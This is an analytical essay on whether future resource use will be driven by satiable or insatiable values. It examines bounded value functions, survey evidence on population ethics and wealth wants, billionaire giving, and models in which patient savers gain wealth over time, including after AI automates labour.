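A bounded view can avoid the problem of the background by limiting the value of the difference that humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If a difference of size d has value d/(d + k), the view is satiable only if k is small compared with the accessible universe, which MacAskill takes to contain roughly 10^22 stars. He thinks our intuitions imply that a common-sense utopia around one star would achieve at least half the maximum value, which would make k at most one star system.

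His main objection to such views is that they violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 10. Plan A adds 10 either way, so the universe ends up worth 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and 1 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 21 or 11. Plan B dominates because it offers even chances of 11 and 21 instead of 10 and 20. But if making a difference of size d has value d/(d + 1), plan A scores 0.91 on average and plan B scores 0.73. On such a view, plan A is better because it makes our own contribution more even, although it gives the universe worse prospects.

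Another difficulty concerns suffering and other bads. One could subtract all the bads from all the goods and then apply the ceiling to the result, which MacAskill calls joint aggregation, or apply a limit to the goods and to the bads separately and then add the two. With g star systems of goods, b of bads, k = 1 and the same limit on each side, separate aggregation gives g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1). Joint aggregation applies the curve to g − b. They can disagree completely:

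| Future | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| One good star system and no bads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 star systems, all good | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| 10^22 star systems, one bad | just under 0.5 | just under 1 |
| 10^22 star systems, 99 bad | about 0.01 | just under 1 |
| Half good and half bad, plus one more good | about 0 | 0.5 |

The third row is MacAskill's case of one part in 10^22. The first good star system achieves half the possible value, so the first bad one takes away as much. If world wealth is $400 trillion, this is equivalent to spending about four millionths of a cent on bad things. The last row shows what he calls *scale tipping*. On joint aggregation, if goods and bads balance across the universe, one extra good star system moves the future from no better than extinction to halfway to the best possible future.

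MacAskill doubts that badness has any limit. Someone who accepted a limit would, in a future already near it, add any amount of further suffering to gain a small amount of good. Without a limit on bads, separate aggregation makes even one bad star system in the accessible universe unacceptable, and joint aggregation becomes pessimistic. If a near-perfect future is worth 1 and each bad star system in excess of the good ones is a loss of 1, then a 99% chance of a near-perfect future and a 1% chance of a future with a thousand more bad star systems than good ones have a combined expected value of about −9, so extinction would be better.

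MacAskill concludes that only a narrow and implausible set of bounded views makes a near-best future easy to reach. But a view can be hard to satisfy without giving its holders much reason to compete for resources. People who aggregate goods and bads separately are satiable about goods, so if nobody else would create suffering, they would have nearly all they want once they had a hundred star systems. If their neighbours would create suffering, and there is no limit on how much it counts, they are linear about bads and want territory to prevent that suffering, as negative utilitarians do.

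### Values that stay satiable

The argument about small steps applies only to views that add everything into a single total, which many human values don't do. If a woman wants her children to flourish, happy families in another galaxy don't even partly satisfy that desire. She has no background total that would make her utility linear in resources, and it levels off after a modest amount. The objection about stochastic dominance doesn't apply to her either. She doesn't rank universes by how much good they contain, so she can consistently turn down a plan that improves the prospects of the universe but puts her children at risk.

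In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, Lukas Gloor said the common-sense utopia appeals to him because it ensures continuity for people who already exist. He added that many of them don't have goals that need especially many resources.

Some impartial values can also stay satiable. If value depends on how many different kinds of worthwhile life exist, then once we have created every kind we can, another copy adds nothing, whether the rest of the universe is full or empty. David Manheim suggested in the same discussion that valuing variety could let a limited number of people achieve most of the possible value. That number depends on how many kinds there are. If there are more worthwhile kinds than lives the accessible universe can support, people who value variety have as much reason to expand as total utilitarians do.

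Common sense also supports a low ceiling on value. MacAskill's intuition was that a common-sense utopia lasting five billion years captures at least one part in 10^22 of all possible value. He called the opposite conclusion the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism, mainly because of the gambles it implies. Tyler John, a researcher and philanthropic adviser, replied that a cut-off at some particular number of people would be a "really weird thing to have written in the stars".

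John's objection is strong if the ceiling is supposed to be a fact about morality, since it is hard to see what would fix it at one number rather than another. The objection is much weaker against a ceiling on what someone wants, because a person can be content with a village without any deep justification for stopping there. The ceiling on wants is the one that matters for predicting who will compete for resources.

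### Could total utilitarians have diminishing returns?

Three aims from the last section might give a total utilitarian diminishing returns: producing infinite value, cooperating with distant civilisations, and bargaining with whoever runs a simulation. Cooperation is more relevant in a large universe, which probably contains more partners.

MacAskill adds that learning how to deal with distant partners also has diminishing returns. But a civilisation need not run out of good partners if they are much larger than it is. A farmer who supplies a tiny part of the world's wheat can sell twice as much at the same price. Similarly, if a partner with a million times our resources values what we do here, our whole contribution could be too small to make it value further contributions much less, and each of our galaxies would get us about as much in trade as the last. Returns from this trade would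 diminish only if our partners wanted just a little of what we can offer.

Tarsney and Thomas describe a stranger way to influence a distant civilisation. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy can send messages to average utilitarians in the Milky Way but can't otherwise affect them. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with short, bland lives and send proof. This would pull the average wellbeing of the background towards zero, so the average utilitarians would make choices more like those of total utilitarians. The returns diminish: if the background starts with Z lives, the first Z neutral animals halve its average, and the next Z lower it by only a sixth of the original figure. But the Andromedans could then stop and spend the rest of their resources on happy lives, at constant returns. An aim with diminishing returns doesn't make a total utilitarian satiable as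 long as creating happy lives remains a worthwhile alternative.

Infinite value is different, because any chance of it might outweigh every finite good. Suppose each galaxy devoted to producing it has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. Three million galaxies, or 0.015% of the accessible universe, would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Total utilitarians who cared only about whether they succeeded would still want the remaining galaxies, but would accept very little risk to get them. If the chance per galaxy were one in 10^15, all 20 billion galaxies would give about a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, and the last billion would add almost exactly as much to that chance as the first.

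## How common are insatiable values among people?

A total utilitarian would always value another galaxy, but few people are total utilitarians. MacAskill describes values on a cosmic scale as very unusual today. He also thinks most people probably have no consistent scale of value, in which case no curve like R/(R + k) describes what they want. The evidence about what people want comes from answers to hypothetical questions and from how they spend ordinary sums of money, so applying it to a universe of 20 billion galaxies takes a lot of extrapolation.

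### Moral judgements about population size

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 people, mostly or entirely Americans. In the experiment most relevant here, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. Both civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no trouble with overpopulation or depleted resources. Depending on the version, everyone living in them was happy, unhappy or exactly neutral. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the smaller) to 7 (strongly for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. The average ratings were:

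| Sizes compared | Happy people | Neutral people | Unhappy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

A total utilitarian would strongly prefer the larger happy civilisation in every row, because it always contains ten times as much wellbeing. The average participant preferred it less and less as the numbers grew, and slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million, which a small part of one planet could support.

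That answer probably understates what people would want with vast resources. The instructions didn't say whether other human populations existed, and several participants mentioned crowding, which the instructions had ruled out. People who preferred larger happy civilisations also tended to prefer larger neutral ones (a correlation of 0.70), so many participants may have been judging what size of society they like more than how much good it contains.

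Participants' answers also varied widely around these averages. Ratings in the last row for happy people had a standard deviation of about 2 on a seven-point scale, so many participants must have preferred ten billion. An earlier experiment by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, gives a rough idea of how many. Of the people who ranked populations of "10 billion" and "many more", 46% thought the larger one better if everyone's life was excellent, and 35% if everyone's life was good. Some of the others were thinking of overpopulation, but if we take the answers at face value, about a third of people prefer more good lives to fewer. Even fewer are total utilitarians, since people whose values are logarithmic, or who care about both the average and the total, would also prefer the larger population.

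Another experiment measured how people weigh population size against quality of life. Participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness of +100, the best imaginable, with a larger civilisation at a lower level. They answered on a scale from 1 (the happier civilisation was definitely better) to 7 (the larger one was definitely better). When the larger civilisation had 100,000 people at +50, its total happiness was 50 times greater, and the average rating was 2.71. Multiplying its population by 10,000, to a billion, made its total happiness 500,000 times greater but raised the average rating only to 2.91.

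Those ratings came from participants who were told to follow their gut reaction. Participants told to think long and hard gave 3.28 and 3.55. Across the experiment's five choices, reflection moved the ratings for happy populations about half a point towards the total view. MacAskill suggests that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI might become much more likely to adopt linear values. The experiment gives this idea a little support, but the participants who reflected still leaned slightly towards 1,000 very happy people over a billion fairly happy ones. MacAskill also suspects that many people would see the person they would become after long reflection as an undesirable alien and refuse to follow their advice.

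Arithmetic errors could explain some of the results. In a similar experiment, only 47% of participants recognised that the two civilisations had equal totals. But those who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly showed the same preference for a higher average, so such errors don't fully explain the preference.

The participants thought that creating happy people was good, which is evidence that purely person-affecting views are not common. On a scale where 4 meant no better or worse, they gave an average rating of 5.64 to adding one extremely happy person to an empty world, and 4.74 to adding the same person to a world of ten billion neutral people. Average utilitarianism predicts the lower second rating, because one person can hardly change the average of ten billion, and so does a view on which each extra life matters less than the one before. Neither view gives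 its holders as much reason to fill galaxies with happy people as total utilitarianism does.

People were more sensitive to scale when the lives were unhappy. In the table above, the preference for the smaller unhappy civilisation got stronger as the numbers increased, while the preference for the larger happy one weakened and then reversed. Ordinary moral views may therefore be closer to linear in the amount of suffering than in the amount of happiness.

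The weight people give suffering depends heavily on how the question is worded. Caviola and colleagues told one group that the happiness and suffering in a population were mild and equally intense, and asked what percentage of its people would have to be happy for the population to be better than no population at all. The average answer was 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one, though 37% of participants accepted 50% or 51%. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, describes a study that asked people when they would push a button to create a new world. On average, they required about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. If people meant that ratio literally, many would oppose settling space unless the settlers could nearly eliminate misery. The Center adds that it would help to have studies that ask about space settlement directly.

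David Reinstein, who summarised two independent evaluations of the paper by Caviola and colleagues, called it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about people's general intuitions. A bigger gap for our purposes is that the experiments measured only which outcomes people think are better. Someone can sincerely think ten billion happy people would be better than one billion without being willing to give up anything to bring them about.

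### Scale and giving

The amount people are willing to pay to help often depends little on how much help the money provides. Caviola and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Desvousges and colleagues in which people were willing to pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone whose concern for birds was linear in the number helped should offer up to 100 times as much to help 200,000 birds as to help 2,000, if they could afford it.

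This result may mean that people's concern for birds is nearly satisfied by helping 2,000 of them, which would make it a satiable value. Or people may have been thinking of birds in general and paid no attention to the number. The second reading is plausible because the result holds mainly when people judge each number without seeing the others. If it is right, the same people might care about scale when planning what to do with a galaxy, where the numbers would be hard to overlook.

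People also pay more attention to proportions than to totals. In a 2006 study by Bartels, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, but the effect shrank when they thought about it more. Preferring the larger share is probably a mistake that most of them would want to correct. Someone who cares about the share of people saved has satiable values, because a share can't exceed 100%, so correcting the mistake might make their values less satiable.

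### How much money people want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. Depending on the country, between 8% and 39% of people wanted as much money as they could get.

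Quartz reports that the sums were hypothetical prizes. It also cites the study's calculation that, for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million works out at $25,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million is $250,000 a year. Most people therefore chose an amount that would make them comfortable or rich but is tiny compared with the largest fortunes, even though they would have given up nothing by choosing more.

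The question was about the respondent's own life, so the answers are better evidence of self-interested wants than of moral ones. A total utilitarian who wanted little for herself could have picked $1 million without thinking about what else the money could do. The people who wanted as much as possible probably included some with philanthropic plans, but Bain and Bongiorno found that the group tended to be younger city-dwellers who valued power, success and independence, which suggests that most were not thinking of charity. An answer of "as much as possible" also doesn't show whether a want is linear or logarithmic, because both kinds always favour more.

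Rich countries did not have systematically more or fewer people with unlimited wants than poor ones, so economic growth may not make people easier to satisfy. But the wealth gaps between countries today are tiny compared with the gap between today's economy and one that uses a whole galaxy. The question is also implicitly about what money can buy today. Nobody can currently buy an extra thousand years of life, and someone who is content with $10 million might want more if they could.

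Bain and Bongiorno also studied whether new wants replace satisfied ones as people get richer. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* uses a representative survey of 11,865 Americans, conducted in several waves over 16 years. Earlier researchers had used selected parts of the same data to argue that wants are insatiable. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the new analysis challenges that conclusion, and journals have resisted it, arguing that overturning a foundational principle of economics takes very strong evidence. Their resistance is not evidence for or against the analysis. Even if the analysis is right, it covers only the range of incomes found among Americans.

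### A weak want can take nearly everything

These studies count people, but the future use of resources depends at least as much on each person's mix of wants. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a world in which AI has automated the economy and made the people in charge millions or billions of times richer than we are. If those people have even a weak linear want, they could spend nearly all their resources on it.

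The standard model for this is a *quasilinear* utility function, U = f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves, y is what they spend on others, and f rises more and more slowly. Each dollar spent on others adds 1 to U, so the person spends on themselves only until another dollar spent that way would add less than 1, and every further dollar goes to others.

For example, suppose someone values each dollar spent on others at 1 and values spending x dollars a year on herself at f(x) = a × ln(x), with a equal to $10 million a year. An extra dollar spent on herself then adds a/x, which is 1 when x is $10 million. On an income of $50,000, a dollar spent on herself is worth 200 times as much to her as a dollar spent on others, so she gives nothing and looks entirely selfish. With the same values, she would give half of a $20 million income and 99% of a $1 billion income. What people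 do with ordinary incomes is therefore very weak evidence of what they would do with a galaxy.

It also means the shape of f hardly matters for this question. If wellbeing levels off completely at some income, spending on oneself stops there or earlier. If wellbeing keeps rising with the logarithm of income, that spending still stops at a fixed amount. Everything above that amount goes to the linear want. The epsilon-magnanimity of Bostrom and colleagues uses very few resources, but nearly everything goes to even a slight linear want because it is the only one still unsatisfied.

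The important assumption is that the value of y is linear. Altruistic wants can diminish too, as the bird study suggests. The table shows how much this matters for three hypothetical people who each give away 6% of a $100 million annual income and use the rest for themselves. It lists how much each would give away at other incomes, using the earlier definition of curvature (0 for a linear want, 1 for a logarithmic one).

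| Wants | $50,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism linear, own wants of any positive curvature | 0% | 6% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Altruism with curvature 1, own wants with curvature 2 | 0.003% | 6% | 32% | 89% |
| Altruism and own wants both with curvature 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

In the second row, neither want is linear, but giving still comes to dominate because it saturates more slowly. In the last row, the two wants saturate at the same speed, so the split never changes, and the person would still use 94% of a galaxy for themselves.

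### What very rich people do with their money

Billionaires are the closest available test of the model. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires held about $16 trillion in 2025. Assuming a real return of 5%, that wealth earns $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, equal to about 6% of that income. The essay also cites evidence that wealth is only weakly related to the share of their money that people give to charity, and that the correlation might be negative within rich countries. The last row of the table fits this evidence better than the other two.

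But the $50 billion figure is a weak test. In a note, MacAskill bases it on the roughly $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so their share is $40 billion to $50 billion if they give in proportion to their wealth. This assumes that billionaires give the same fraction of their wealth as people with much smaller fortunes, so we can't use the estimate to tell whether that fraction rises with wealth within the group. MacAskill also notes that the 50 biggest American donors gave around $16 billion in 2024 and that a third of billionaires live in the United States. Tripling $16 billion gives about the same total, although some of those donors aren't billionaires.

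He adds in another note that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. If so, they spend $100 billion to $250 billion a year, including $50 billion to $200 billion on themselves, and reinvest the remaining $550 billion to $700 billion of their income. Their own consumption would then be about 0.3% to 1.3% of their wealth.

This supports half of the model, because billionaires seem to have nearly run out of things they want to consume. It doesn't show what the rest of the money is for. Someone who reinvests may intend to give the money away later, leave it to their children or simply keep control of a company, and the annual figures look the same in each case. If the money eventually goes to charity, the 6% greatly understates how altruistic billionaires are. If they want to keep control for its own sake, they already have an insatiable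 want unrelated to altruism.

### Insatiable wants that are not altruistic

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the desire that comes to dominate as people get richer need not be altruistic. They describe people as wanting more of various things they like, including their own power. Several of these desires could use up a universe's resources.

One insatiable value is the desire for more life for oneself. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000 copies. Such a person would value each additional copy equally, much as total utilitarians value each additional equally happy person, though total utilitarians want the best lives possible, whoever lives them. Nobody has measured how common the desire for copies is, because nobody can have them. Someone who wants a longer life to avoid death, or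 to see their grandchildren grow up, might not care at all about having a copy. Still, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, which uses simulated copies of oneself as an example, calls linear preferences "reasonably likely".

People can also value ownership for its own sake. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of people collecting galaxies like stamps. A collector who values each additional galaxy equally has linear preferences and would want more until none were left. One who wants a galaxy of each type would be satisfied sooner, perhaps with a few hundred.

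Keynes called the desire to outrank others a relative need. For example, someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rival has. If the rival has one, two are enough. But if both want to have more than the other, each has a reason to keep building until they run out of resources, and both would benefit from an agreement to stop at a few. Two people with linear values couldn't save resources this way, because each would lose something by stopping.

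The desire to spread a creed can be satiable or linear in resources. Followers who want everyone alive to worship their god need only enough resources to persuade or govern the existing population. Followers who want as many worshippers as possible always want more resources, just as a total utilitarian does. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that someone might want more and more shrines to their own image, even knowing that the shrines benefit no one else. Even if such insatiable desires are rare, they could matter a great deal if the people who hold them were the only ones who still had a use for distant galaxies.

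Wanting one's family to survive is satiable, but wanting as many descendants as possible is linear. People's choices about how many children to have provide some evidence of which desire is more common. According to Forethought's essay, American fertility fell below four children per woman in the late 19th century, and if it had stayed at four or above, the country would now have more than a billion people. Americans became much richer over the same period and could have supported more children. Most evidently did not want as many descendants as they could afford, although a small minority who did would be hard to see in national averages.

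## Do values that never saturate gain ground by saving more?

Few people today want as many galaxies as they can get. But if those who do save more than everyone else, their share of wealth grows every year, even if no one else adopts their values.

### Selection for patience

Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) argues that competition among people who plan far ahead doesn't favour selfish aims over generous ones, contrary to the common expectation that it will strip away kindness over time and leave only self-interest. Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they mean to do with them later. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. She would gather resources just as he does, or work with others to stop him, and use her share to make people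 happy later.

Christiano thinks selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and may work in politics on what government will look like in a century instead of on this year's victories. He concludes that, if selection works efficiently, the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

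Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals, including humans, mostly pursue nearby goals, so evolution made them expand by giving them short-sighted drives that happen to cause expansion. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children form their own, and a foundation has to hire staff from the general population, whose values slowly replace the founder's. He expects both obstacles to weaken if machine intelligence lets one generation choose the values of the next.

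He then asks what people want for the distant future once near-term interests are set aside. He thinks the answer is mostly their stated moral preferences, though he admits that his evidence comes largely from academics and intellectuals. His own values are roughly aggregative. He guesses that a successful bargain among everyone's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse by those values than getting his own way, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

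### The growth rate of a saver's share

Suppose an agent can earn a return r on savings, has a pure time preference of ρ, and spends on something with curvature η. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars, but the agent counts next year's benefits slightly less, by ρ. The agent gains by shifting spending between the two years until the last dollar spent does equally well in both. This requires the worth of an extra dollar to fall each year by about r − ρ. At a curvature of 1, spending has to rise at that same rate to make this happen, and at a curvature of 2 only half as fast. The growth rate is therefore

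(r − ρ)/η.

An agent with constant curvature who lives off wealth spends a fixed fraction of it each year, so their wealth and spending grow at the same rate. With a return of 5%, a time preference of 1% and a curvature of 1, the agent spends 1% of their wealth each year and reinvests the rest of the return, so growth is 4% a year. Raising either time preference to 3% or curvature to 2 increases annual spending to 3% of wealth and cuts growth to 2%.

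If a group's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, with continuous compounding, its wealth relative to theirs increases by a factor of about 22,000 over 500 years. A group that started with 1% of all wealth would then have over 99% of it.

Here are the growth rates for other combinations at the same 5% return:

| Pure time preference | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
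|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | always postpones | 4% | 2% |
| 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | −2% | −1% | −0.5% |

Patience and low curvature are separate advantages. The wealth of someone with no time preference and a curvature of 2 grows at 2.5%, slower than that of someone with a time preference of 3% and a curvature of 0.5. But low curvature only helps people whose time preference is below the return on capital. In the bottom row, it makes people spend their fortunes faster, because they would rather spend now and barely mind spending a lot at once.

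Satiable values have high curvature, at least once their holders are rich. If the value of a year's spending c is c/(c + k), curvature is close to 2 for rich holders, so their wealth keeps growing at about half the rate of someone with logarithmic values. Other satiable values slow growth much more. If the value of spending is 1 − e^(−c/k), curvature is c/k, which rises as spending rises. Spending then grows by a fixed amount each year, 4% of k in the example, and after 500 years it is only 20k higher than at the start. Over the same period, the spending of an equally patient person with logarithmic values would grow by a factor of nearly 500 million.

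### Saving for ever

One cell in the table has no growth rate because the agent in that case has no best plan. Waiting always looks better than spending. The formula gives 8%, but wealth that earns 5% can't grow at 8%.

Someone with a linear value is the clearest case. With a time preference of 1%, a dollar invested at 5% for a century and then spent is worth about 55 times as much to them as a dollar spent today. If they wait two centuries, it is worth nearly 3,000 times as much. They can always do better by spending later, but if they wait forever they achieve nothing.

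The paradox goes away if there is an end date. An agent who saw more than a 4% chance each year of losing everything would spend at once. The return on capital might also fall below her time preference, which would have to happen eventually if a civilisation ran out of new territory to settle. A patient total utilitarian would then save while growth lasts and spend when it stops. Until then, an outsider couldn't easily tell from her behaviour that she cared about anyone's welfare.

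Even far less extreme values call for a lot of saving. Under the formula, people with no time preference save a fraction 1/η of the income from their wealth, or half of it when the curvature η is 2. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, showed that this fraction doesn't depend on the interest rate. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, quotes Ramsey's admission that the saving his analysis implies is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". People who sincerely hold aggregative views may therefore save much less than those views recommend.

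### When savers share one economy

So far the return on capital has been treated as fixed, but if savers come to own most of an economy, their saving affects that return. Ramsey considered families that live for ever and differ in how much they discount the future. He assumed that each could reach "bliss", the greatest utility it could conceive of, on a finite income, and that none could survive on less than some minimum income.

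Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep saving until they reach bliss, while those whose discount rate is above it run down their wealth, and borrow where they can, until they are barely surviving.

In Ramsey's economy, the thrifty stop saving only because their wants are eventually satisfied. A family with unlimited wants would keep adding to its capital as long as the return exceeded its discount rate, and each addition would lower the return. Eventually, a fortune that once paid for bliss would no longer be enough. Satisfied families with higher discount rates and no extra savings would then begin to spend down their capital. So people with modest wants can't count on keeping the small share they need unless they are also patient or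 have saved more than enough.

Growth changes who wins. If the whole economy grows at a rate g, a group keeps its share only if the return on capital is at least ρ + η × g. The group with the lowest such number can keep up when nobody else can. Say g is 2% and there are three groups:

| Group | Time preference | Curvature | Return needed to keep up | Growth once the return is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
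| Patient, logarithmic | 1% | 1 | 3% | 2% |
| Impatient, logarithmic | 3% | 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Patient, higher curvature | 1% | 2 | 5% | 1% |

As the patient logarithmic group comes to own nearly all wealth, the return settles at 3%, since at any higher return the group's wealth would outgrow the economy. The other two groups never vanish, but their shares shrink towards zero. The wealth of the group with higher curvature grows only one percentage point a year more slowly than the patient group's, half the gap in the earlier example, because its rivals' saving has pushed down the return.

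Once an economy stops growing, η × g is zero, so only patience matters. Low curvature therefore helps a group while civilisation is expanding, but not after civilisation has settled everything it can reach. Even during the expansion, a linear value doesn't guarantee success. If the economy grows at 2%, a group with linear values and a time preference of 2.5% would lose to a logarithmic group with no time preference.

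Economists have proved similar results for economies with uncertainty, where the value people place on extra money also determines how much risk they will bear. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) shows that an investor survives in the long run if and only if they have the lowest "survival index", which depends on their patience, risk aversion and the accuracy of their beliefs about growth. If investors differ only in their beliefs, those who are wrong eventually lose out. But Yan's calibrations suggest that this process is extremely slow, and if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market.

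A slightly more patient group with mistaken beliefs can beat a better-informed one. Muraviev's *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) extends Yan's model to investors who learn from a public signal. In some cases, an investor who wrongly dismisses the signal as noise outlasts one who trusts it far too much. Only one type of investor survives in this model too, and lower effective risk aversion is an advantage in a growing economy.

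### What grows need not be altruism

None of these models specifies what people are saving for. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that people with impartial, altruistic views are likely to save more so they can help more people later, and that they might have more children for similar reasons. But it notes that values which don't discount the future can be selfish or part of a misguided ideology. It also raises the possibility that discounting the future is morally right, in which case selection would favour mistaken values.

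Rivalry is one non-altruistic motive that does well. In Muraviev's model, people judge their consumption against a standard that rises with the general level, much like the relative needs that Keynes described. Among people whose curvature is above 1, the person who compares most survives, because a rising standard keeps future money useful. According to his consumption formula, someone with a curvature of 2 whose standard rises exactly as fast as the economy saves like someone with a curvature of 1 who makes no comparison. Among people with a curvature below 1, the effect reverses, and those who compare least survive.

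Patient values can be satiable. Someone who wants one village to last for a million years cares about the far future as much as any total utilitarian, but would stop saving once the village was secure. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect concern for the far future to become more influential, but much less reason to expect that concern to be linear. In the population judgements in the previous section, people cared less and less about extra happy lives as the numbers rose, which suggests it often wouldn't be.

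Total utilitarians would also have to outsave billionaires, who by the estimates in the previous section spend or give away only 0.6% to 1.6% of their wealth each year. A person with a time preference of 1% and logarithmic values would spend 1%, so the very rich already behave roughly like the fastest-growing saver in the first example, whether because they like control, care about their heirs or have nothing else they want to buy. An altruist who earned the same return and spent nothing would gain on them by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points a year, and would need about 600 to 1,700 years to gain a factor of 22,000.

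Christiano thinks that, by aggregative standards, altruists would produce most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, mainly because self-interest gives people little reason to create large happy populations. But if value increases linearly with resources, most of the possible value would still be lost because altruists would control so small a share.

### Whether there is enough time

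Compounding is slow at first. A gap of two percentage points in annual growth multiplies a group's relative wealth by 1.5 in twenty years and by 7 in a century. People who hold one millionth of the world's wealth would have about seven millionths after a hundred years, and would need almost 700 years to match everyone else's combined wealth.

Forethought considers this a serious problem for the argument. If people make the major decisions about the future soon, and those decisions persist, patient values won't have time to take over. For example, if a few governments divided up the galaxies this century, the shares would reflect who was powerful at the time, and it would matter little who would have been richest in the year 3000.

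The strength of the objection depends on what gets settled. If people divide up claims to galaxies but can still sell them, selection continues, because impatient owners can sell to patient ones. Such trade could even be much faster than saving. Selection stops only if the settlement prevents owners from losing what they have, for example through permanent laws or a single authority that never changes its aims. Christiano accepted something close to this in the comments on his essay. He wrote that he hadn't dealt with the important changes in values that could happen in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle the transition well, but put the chance below 90%.

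One commenter also doubted that anyone could build planners with stable values in time, or that such planners would be efficient enough to survive among competitors built differently. Christiano answered that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory first. That exception is important because the objection about early settlement is that someone might win such a victory.

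### Keeping a fortune and its purpose together

A fortune also has to survive for centuries. With a 1% chance of seizure each year, it has about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 500 years. If everyone faces the same risk, relative shares don't change on average. But governments are more likely to seize a vast hoard that nobody seems to be using than money spread among millions of households, so patient savers may face a higher risk than spenders.

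Taxes affect the advantages of patience and low curvature differently. If a flat tax took two percentage points off everyone's 5% return, the gap in growth between people with time preferences of 1% and 3% would stay at two points, given a curvature of 1. The gap between people with curvatures of 1 and 2 would shrink from two points to one. A tax that rose with wealth could erase both advantages. American law also requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, so a foundation earning 5% doesn't grow.

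A bigger difficulty is that people may not care about their heirs. Ramsey also worked out the case where they don't care at all, so each person saves while young and spends everything before death. Patient people then hold more capital on average than impatient ones, but their share doesn't grow from one generation to the next. Real people fall somewhere between this case and the family that lives for ever. About half of what Americans leave behind seems to be money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned to.

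Even heirs who keep the money may not keep the founder's values. Suppose a generation lasts about 30 years, heirs keep those values with some fixed probability, and the money otherwise goes to whatever ordinary people want. Over 17 generations, a 90% chance per generation leaves about 17% of the fortune serving the founder's values, so they still gain by a factor of nearly 4,000 against slower savers. With a 50% chance, less than one hundred-thousandth still serves them, which more than cancels the factor of 22,000 gained by saving more. The break-even chance is about 56%. Loyal heirs are therefore about as important as patience, and Christiano's argument depends heavily on his hope that future technology will provide them.

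### After machines replace human labour

Recent interest in these questions comes from economists who expect AI to change how wealth accumulates. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reply that he was probably wrong about the past. Extra hammers are less useful without enough workers to use them, so accumulating capital lowers its returns and raises wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that capital doesn't easily replace labour.

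If robots and computers could do all the work, this correction would disappear. Returns would stay high however much capital people accumulated, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person gets everything. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63. If some people persistently saved more than others, inequality would keep rising.

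Trammell and Patel also think the likely winners are those who start out richest, save the most, strike the right balance between risk and growth, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. A family that spent its fortune would probably never recover, since nobody could earn one back by working. Trammell and Patel expect more people to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and more of the world's income to go to foundations that spend slowly. The 5% rule would hardly restrain these foundations, because the two expect returns many times higher than 5%. In a note introducing the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's "most patient and sophisticated" AI investors would control all the galaxies.

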